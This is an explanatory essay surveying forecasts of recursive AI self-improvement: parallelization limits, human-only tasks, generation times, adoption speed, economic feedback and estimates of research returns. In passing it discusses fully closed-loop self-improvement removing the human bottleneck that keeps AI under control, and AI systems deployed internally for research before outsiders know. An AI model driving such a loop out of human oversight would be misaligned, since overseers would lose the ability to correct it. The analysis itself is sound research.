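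Lambert has considerably revised his view of AI's usefulness. In 2025, he thought research was arguably slowing down. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), published in September, describes thousands of agents working fairly productively at OpenAI and Anthropic. He still calls his position moderate, and argues that the culture around these companies amplifies any concern about AI. The thousands of agents don't contradict his March argument, because companies with thousands of staff could be running only a few agents per person.

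### Erdil's case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil started from revenue. The world's remote work is worth roughly $20 trillion a year in wages, and the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. He expected that growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation.

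This extrapolation would be badly wrong if AI greatly accelerated its own development, so Erdil argued separately against a software intelligence explosion. He thought a researcher's job would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that progress would be limited by experiments and data as well as by thinking. He also pointed out that many software advances only work with a lot of computing power, so past rates of software progress may have depended on the growth in chips that accompanied them.

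Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. If his arguments failed, he thought a software explosion was about as likely as not.

Erdil also argues that the first AI systems able to do all remote work would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replaced. He inferred this from the speed of computers on different tasks. They are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and perhaps a thousand times faster at translation, but AI agents were less than ten times faster at research tasks on the web. The need for computing power could delay the automation of the whole economy, but it is a weak reason to expect a delay in automating AI research, which employs very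 few people. Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, which is equivalent to about four million brains.

Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is hard to reconcile with that view, but it doesn't refute the 10% chance he gave to a tenfold acceleration with hardly any new chips. He does not appear to have published a revised forecast since.

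### Research that has to happen in sequence

The standard model also understates the difficulty of using many agents at once. It assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, however many there are already. If λ is 0.8, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress about 1,600 times faster. A year of progress would then take about five and a half hours, which is less time than a single large experiment can take.

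Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this kind of extrapolation is implausible. The article is his summary of a longer paper. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

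Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. If E is the research effort available and P is the amount that current methods can use at once, then

useful research effort = the smaller of E and P

He thinks E has usually been smaller, so economists could ignore P. If automation multiplies E by thousands, P may become the limit.

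AI research has to happen partly in sequence because many computations depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten each one. Suppose that finding a better training method takes 50 two-day experiments in a row, each designed using the results of the last, for a total of 100 days. A million automated researchers could plan each experiment almost instantly and try thousands of variants at every step, which might reduce the number of steps. If 30 steps were still necessary, the work would take 60 days.

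Coordination is the other obstacle. The researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The outcome depends on how quickly P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the standard model's predictions hold.
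- If P grows more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but it won't keep rising.

This weakens the usual argument from historical data. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, both Trammell's model and the standard one imply that there will be no explosion with fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, the standard model implies an explosion, but under Trammell's model an explosion may or may not occur.

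Trammell himself thinks that automating research will probably still produce an explosion. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records, so the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in P. Developers could also make the systems smarter or train them to think differently from one another.

His argument weakens some forecasts more than others. Forethought already assumes in its median estimate that 900 times as much labour makes progress only eight times faster. At the same rate of diminishing returns, ten thousand times as much labour would make progress about 17 times faster, instead of 1,600 times. A limit on parallel work might therefore barely change the initial speed-up Forethought forecasts, although it could matter later as the workforce grows.

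Nobody has measured how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The experiment would also show whether better coordination tools raise the limit.

### The tasks AI cannot do

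Even if a company coordinated its AI agents perfectly, it would still have to wait for people to do whatever AI could not. The simplest version of this argument is Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job takes a tenth as long, and making AI better at its 90% can't shorten it further.

Karthik Tadepalli builds this idea into the standard model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects that the usual version lets quantity substitute for quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, so a huge amount of one can't fully make up for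 a shortage of another.

Let L be the number of human researchers and s the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L / s^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, tasks cannot replace one another, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The table shows the maximum output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce without AI.

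| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 367 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his central value for σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If people still had to do 10% of the tasks, output would be severely limited with σ at zero, but could rise more than 300-fold with σ at 0.61. The limit starts to constrain output well before output reaches it. With σ at 0.61 and AI supplying 900 times as much labour as the human staff, output would be about 200 times its original level.

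These figures measure research output, and progress speeds up by less. With λ at 0.8, a tenfold rise in output makes progress about six times faster. So when people do 10% of the tasks, even the strictest column allows about six years of progress in one year.

That pace would not last if the human share stayed at 10%, because the percentage growth rate eventually falls when research output has a fixed maximum. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over human tasks. According to Tadepalli, it must do so fast enough that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the maximum output that human tasks allow.

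He finds that this condition probably holds. He took the 96 tasks with recorded human completion times that METR uses to measure time horizons, and estimated how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the maximum about 11-fold, even after he excludes time-horizon growth that came from more computing power.

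Tadepalli's model also requires the cost of running AI to fall fast enough, which is the harder condition to meet. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, both conditions held 49% of the time. Human-only tasks were the sole obstacle in 7% of the simulations, and slow efficiency gains were the sole obstacle in 37%. Both conditions failed in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

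So the paper that makes the argument about human tasks most precise also gives a reason to doubt that they will stop the loop. But that reason depends on METR's tasks being representative of AI research. Lambert mainly objects that we can learn little about the work of the best researchers from tidy tasks with a clear score, and Naam makes a similar objection to time horizons. If AI is automating the tidy tasks quickly and the messy ones slowly, Tadepalli's estimate is too high. New human tasks would hinder the loop even more if they appeared as AI took over the old ones.

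The model also has large omissions. It leaves out experiment compute. The human share can shrink indefinitely but never reach zero, so the model can't represent the scenario many forecasters have in mind, in which AI takes over every task and this limit disappears. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency.

### How long each round takes

Even with full automation, each round of the feedback loop would take time. Ord calls this time the loop's generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. The standard equation omits this delay, as if each improvement helped researchers as soon as it existed.

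This assumption is harmless while progress is slow. In the earlier example, with r at 1.33 and a first doubling of six months, software quality is doubling every three months by about month 23, and faster after that. If researchers had to wait three months or more for a training run to produce a better system, the equation would by then include help from systems still in training.

Ord therefore models progress as a series of steps. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts they add to capability. He proves that capability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

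- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite length of time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite period, and their combined gains must have no upper bound. If the rounds take too long to fit, even enormous gains per round can't compensate.

If every round takes three months, two years contain eight rounds. Capability rises 256-fold if each round doubles it, and about 69-billion-fold if the gains themselves grow, so that the first round multiplies capability by two, the second by four, the third by eight and so on. Neither curve has a vertical asymptote (a date at which capability becomes infinite), because eight finite gains always produce a finite total.

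Now suppose that the first round takes three months and each later round takes 80% as long as the one before. The total time for all the rounds is

3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15 months

Infinitely many rounds would be over by month 15, so capability would pass every finite level by then, even if each round added only the same small amount as the last. But the rounds have to shrink quickly enough. If the nth round took 3/n months (three months, then one and a half, then one), the length of each round would approach zero but the total time would still be infinite.

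Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If no round in the shrinking example could take less than a month, the rounds would reach that minimum after about ten months. Capability, which doubles each round, would have risen 512-fold by month 15 instead of becoming infinite. After that it would grow about 4,000-fold a year until something else slowed it.

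Ord considers a similar path plausible. Growth speeds up while AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally flattens as capability approaches some limit. The acceleration ends some time before progress slows.

Ord's theorem rules out a vertical asymptote when the generation time is fixed, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth. Ord stresses that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of progress every year, with many of the same dangers. Whether years of progress could happen in months depends on how long each generation takes and how much it achieves, which the theorem doesn't settle.

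The rounds would be shorter if developers improved existing models, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Ord's examples include AI systems that fine-tune themselves (adjust a trained model with further training) and systems that rewrite the scaffolding around a model. He estimates that a round takes months if it requires better initial training, but only seconds if it requires better scaffolding. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

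Lambert is optimistic about some of these shortcuts. In 2025, he was confident that developers would learn to keep training a model while customers used it. But he saw post-training as a way to get more out of skills already covered in a model's initial training, and he considered teaching a model entirely new kinds of problem an open research question.

How much post-training contributes to the loop depends on how quickly its gains diminish. Twelve weekly rounds that each improved a model by 5% would make it 80% better while its successor was in training. If the first round gave 5% and the gain then halved every week, the total would be only about 10%.

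Better algorithms could also shorten the initial training. If they made training four times as efficient, a developer could use that gain either to produce an equally good model in a quarter of the time or to train a better model in the same time. Starting a new run every month would bring new models out more often, but each would still take three months to train. Ord shows that such a fixed delay prevents a vertical asymptote, even if improvements arrive continuously.

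### Why the evidence has not settled the dispute

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence for the other. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect an explosion see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI automates a larger share of research, those who expect an explosion think the gains will compound, while sceptics suspect that the easy tasks were automated first.

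In its report on Anthropic, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Some sceptics objected to the lack of public evidence. Others attributed the gains to Anthropic's spending on computing power, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an article by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR considered this explanation and ruled it out.

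Even if METR is right about the cause, a twofold speed-up fits several of the workshop's scenarios. It could be an early stage of an explosion, or most of what AI can contribute before the tasks still done by humans limit further acceleration.

Ord argues that such measurements, taken over a limited period, can neither confirm an explosion nor rule it out without strong assumptions about how the trend continues. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard model would suggest that the measure will reach infinity within a finite time, but it never does if the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month.

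Two kinds of information would be more useful than another measurement of overall speed. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would be evidence for an expanding pie. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

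## The case that adoption and institutions set the pace

An intelligence explosion inside an AI company would not, by itself, change hospitals, courts or factories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that those changes will take decades, however fast the research goes. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today. They object to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species whose progress decides what happens to society.

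### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and use of the products spreads through the economy. In a July 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a final stage, adaptation, in which organisations rearrange their work around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

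Electricity is the main precedent cited for this view. Factory owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been and gained little. The benefits came when they rebuilt factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. This took about 40 years.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But safety limited how much each round could expand on the last, and the process took more than two decades.

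Safer kinds of work also present obstacles to adoption. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI systems may have to learn the practices of each sector, or even each company, separately. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI developers rapidly scale up drug tests or trials of economic policy.

Narayanan's lecture adds evidence about reliability. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing each task. A business can give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but can hardly leave the second unsupervised. Narayanan and his colleagues compared models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

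In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argues instead that businesses adopt a technology quickly once it is useful enough to make economic sense. He cites studies of electrification and computerised machinery. If he is right, a 40-year climb in a country's average adoption could consist of many quick local changes, each starting when the technology became good enough for one more use. Better AI models won't shorten delays in adoption much if slow institutions cause them, but if the wait is for good enough technology, a rapid rise in capability could make AI worth adopting in many places at once.

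### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. They don't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and they say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of knowledge and tools, though human biology has changed little. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI.

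Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. In many tasks, they think, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction would be wrong if AI clearly beat the best human teams, but not if it only tied with them.

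This is a better argument against godlike AI than against an intelligence explosion. For the software loop to work, AI research has to be enough like chess that AI can do it nearly as well without people, but AI doesn't have to be able to predict elections or the weather a year ahead.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from their view that most risks come from how people use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they argue against nonproliferation, their term for trying to limit who has powerful AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would have to license new models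 and restrict access to existing ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. For cyberattacks, this means paying people to report software flaws and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. For biological attacks, it means better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

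They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising a company. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to work together.

Their case against restriction is weaker if an intelligence explosion is possible. A delay of a few months achieves little when progress is steady. But Forethought estimated about a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, at least three years of AI progress would happen within four months. At that pace, a few months' delay would temporarily keep a large jump in capability from attackers. Resilience would also be harder to achieve, because hospitals would have only months, instead of possibly years, to prepare for attacks.

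### What they now think about automated AI research

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about AI doing AI research. They accepted that it might speed up the invention of new methods without limit, but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden breakthrough. They also doubted that more research would bring proportionate progress, pointing to a study of over a billion citations that found it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

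By July 2026, Narayanan was taking the possibility of a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, more seriously. His lecture defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He said companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, but that this would not automatically produce humanlike AI, transform the economy or lead to superintelligence. Even if AI replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers, clinical trials would still be necessary, and they often take 10 to 15 years.

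Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest at work with a clear test of success, such as making models cheaper to run. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), he and Kapoor helped test AI on other kinds of research. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and six days. The people who had written those papers then judged the agents' two results and rejected both.

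Part of the explanation is in the agents' logs. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with time left and more than half of one of their budgets unspent.

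These were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their known position in the debate could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Some of the failures look fixable. Better supporting software could make an agent use its whole budget, for example, although poor judgement about which ideas to abandon is probably harder to correct. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if the remaining bottlenecks are easy to remove, improvements in AI capability should greatly speed up AI progress.

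Mathematics offers some evidence on the other side. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to finding the surprising connections between fields that he associates with great scientific creativity. By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, attributes such successes to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks the same qualities help in AI research. But mathematical solutions can be checked, so these successes don't show that AI can judge which open-ended research is worth doing.

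In September 2026, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research AI had automated. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because they will still do the hard-to-define work that connects the tasks. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may converge on the same ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances more slowly.

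METR later estimated, in its November assessment, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This suggests that automating tasks can speed up the whole process, but a doubling could still be the gradual change that Narayanan expects.

The clearest change is in his view of regulation. In 2025, he and Kapoor approved of regulators' focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency rules. In the September note, Narayanan called fully closed-loop self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power thresholds. He considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping AI under control, and a closed loop could remove it. This brings him closer to people who worry about an intelligence explosion, though he doubts one is near.

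### How much people use AI, and what they gain

More than a billion people now use AI, but that number is weak evidence of how much they depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about an earlier finding that about 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, and someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user.

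Revenue gives a better idea of how intensively people use AI. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. This is very fast growth, since OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. But $100 billion is only 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays in wages for remote work. The comparison probably understates how much work AI does, because AI can be much cheaper than the labour it replaces.

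AI has changed how software engineers work more than how much they produce. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. If AI did that part instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would produce 50% more. He argues that the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it, may be growing.

Economists disagree about whether AI has raised overall US productivity. On the optimistic side, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025. On this account, productivity follows a J-curve, in which businesses first spend time and money reorganising for little gain, then enter a "harvest phase". An *Economist* article, which The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*,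 put 2025 growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* starts from a higher measured rate of about 2.5%, but finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle.

Disappointing productivity figures are compatible with both slow adoption and a coming boom, because productivity varies from year to year for many reasons and, under a J-curve, results would also be weak at first.

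Data centre construction is easier to see in the national figures. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that US output would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology.

But leaving out a category of spending doesn't show what would have happened without it, because some of the workers and money would have gone to other projects. The calculation also counts what companies spend on building AI but not what anyone gains from using it. ColoradoBiz notes that the effect of business and consumer use on economic growth is harder to measure.

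### What slow adoption limits

The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to become so capable as a result that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant.

Slow adoption elsewhere is little reason to doubt that the loop Chan and colleagues describe could start, because it runs through the developer's own research workforce. The developer already understands the work it is automating and gains directly from doing it faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that leading companies' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly through AI.

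Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's effects will be slow holds even if the invention of methods speeds up arbitrarily. Their essay therefore doesn't support citing slow adoption as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But it assumes that risks arise mainly when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Internal deployment blurs this distinction, because a company that puts AI systems in charge of its research is already using them for something consequential, possibly before anyone outside knows they exist.

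The second half of the AI Futures Project's reply is less convincing. Much more capable AI could probably solve many reliability and integration problems, and it might quickly learn an organisation's unwritten practices. But it could not observe a patient's five-year survival after only one year, and voters or judges might refuse to give it authority however capable it was. Some barriers would therefore remain after an intelligence explosion.

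Adoption could still affect the loop through money. ColoradoBiz reports that five leading American technology companies were expected to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other major projects. That is seven times the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July, so the spending depends heavily on other businesses' profits and on expectations of future sales. Companies can buy chips years before the adoption they expect, but disappointing sales could make them cut back. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, enough to grow 16-fold in 28 months. If weaker sales stretched the doubling time to 14 months, it would grow fourfold over the same period. A software loop could continue on the smaller stock of chips, but with fewer automated researchers and less computing power for experiments.

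Slow adoption also limits what AI can learn. A company can generate endless practice problems in coding and mathematics, but it can't easily find out in its own offices how doctors handle unusual patients or how a factory copes with a late delivery. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extremely good at AI research but much less capable elsewhere. If general ability depends on such real-world data, a shortage of it would eventually slow the research too. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are gone. For example, few people saw the need for new energy infrastructure until companies began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

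### How adoption could finance an explosion

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied how research and the wider economy could reinforce each other in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their model has two feedback loops:

- In the technological loop, advances in one field make research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers.
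- In the economic loop, AI raises output, and businesses invest some of the extra income in chips and research. The resulting AI systems raise output again.

Diminishing returns weaken both loops. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome them.

An invented example in terms of the standard model shows how the economic loop could tip the balance. Suppose that research is fully automated, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. A 1% improvement in software raises research effort by 1%, which sustains only a further 0.8% improvement, and progress slows. Now suppose that the better software also brings in enough money to raise research effort by another 0.3%. The further improvement is then

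(1 + 0.3) × 0.8 = 1.04%

and progress accelerates. If the first doubling of software quality takes six months, ten doublings take about 53 months instead of 121. The example assumes that revenue turns into working chips immediately. Real delays in building factories and data centres would make the economic loop slower.

The loops are only just strong enough to cause acceleration, so the acceleration here is slight. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, and the model would take 18 years to reach infinity. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold could take many decades to get there.

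They find that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research, while automating 8% would only double the long-run growth rate. The effect rises so steeply because each round of investment funds the next. If every dollar spent on running AI eventually returned 50 cents to reinvest, one dollar would lead to two dollars of total spending. At 90 cents, the total would be ten dollars, and at a dollar or more, it would have no upper limit.

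The six-year result comes from a simulation with less even automation, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Fully automating software research makes the software loop as strong as possible, and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere connects that loop to hardware research, where diminishing returns have been mild, and to the production that pays for more chips.

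A small share of tasks can have this large an effect because Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. More work on the automated tasks then always raises output, but by less and less. If AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector, a thousandfold increase in its work raises output by about 41%, and a millionfold increase doubles it. With an elasticity of 0.5, Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited AI labour would raise output by at most about 11%.

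Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, and they describe the six-year figure as a rough, illustrative calculation that omits them. They cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth trails off because each additional AI worker adds less than the last. They respond that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

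That answer depends on adoption. AI would have to actually do five per cent of the work in laboratories, chip factories and ordinary businesses, not just be capable of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adaptation, it could take organisations years to reach even that level, and much longer to become able to keep handing over new tasks at the necessary speed. Meanwhile, the software loop could advance on the chips that companies already had. Nobody yet knows how much the economic loop would add, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback as a task for future research.

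## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

Research tends to get harder as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while progress per researcher fell sharply. Doubling computer chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, progress will accelerate after full automation only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, which happens when r is above 1.

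Ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1. Over roughly four decades, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about every two years, or some twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore sustained nearly five doublings of density, so r was nearly 5. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the productivity of the whole US economy was only about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if the research workforce had grown in step with its own results, progress would have accelerated in chips and slowed in the wider economy.

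### Estimating r from past growth

Economists infer r from two growth rates. In the standard model, the percentage growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(−β) E^λ. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, the fall in the first factor must cancel the rise in the second:

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of E)

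If software quality doubled ten times while research effort doubled eight times, r would be 1.25.

Growth in training efficiency and growth in research effort are both hard to measure. Researchers have to infer gains in training efficiency by comparing models that differ in size, data and design. They estimate research effort by counting papers, authors, staff or money.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of r from the inputs AI companies use. They assumed that staff and experiment compute both tripled every year and that software quality did too, which puts r at 1. They also list several rival estimates of software progress, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

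| Yearly gain in software quality | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues had no figures for what companies spend running AI systems to do research, so they left it out. This spending was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing the old rate of software progress by the new growth in effort would give a lower r, but it would mix two periods.

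Estimating r by dividing growth rates can be badly wrong even with good data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested this method on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed records. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23%, so division gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the full model to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and about 0.82 for r.

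The two answers differ because division assumes that progress has settled at a steady rate. With the fitted values, growth in testing could sustain improvements of only about 19% a year in the long run, but Stockfish was improving faster than that and had not yet slowed down. Assuming a steady rate therefore creates an error large enough to make a fading feedback loop look explosive, although the fitted value is uncertain enough that r could be slightly above 1.

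Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the US productivity data. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of figures were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. So the low r for the US economy is weak evidence about AI.

### The estimates for AI software

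The best-known estimates for AI come from the research group Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

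The table compares the 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report with the earlier results of Erdil and colleagues, who counted authors instead of papers. Logic solvers are programs that find a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions. Linear programming is a method for problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues, median r | Erdil and colleagues, 90% interval | Ho and Whitfill, 90% interval |
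|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | – | – | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | – |

Every central estimate is above 1, but two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals reach well below it. The intervals are wide because there is little data. For each field, the researchers started from a broad assumption about which values were plausible and updated it on a single number, the average rate of software progress over several years. Before the update, Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for r ran from 0.03 to 37.

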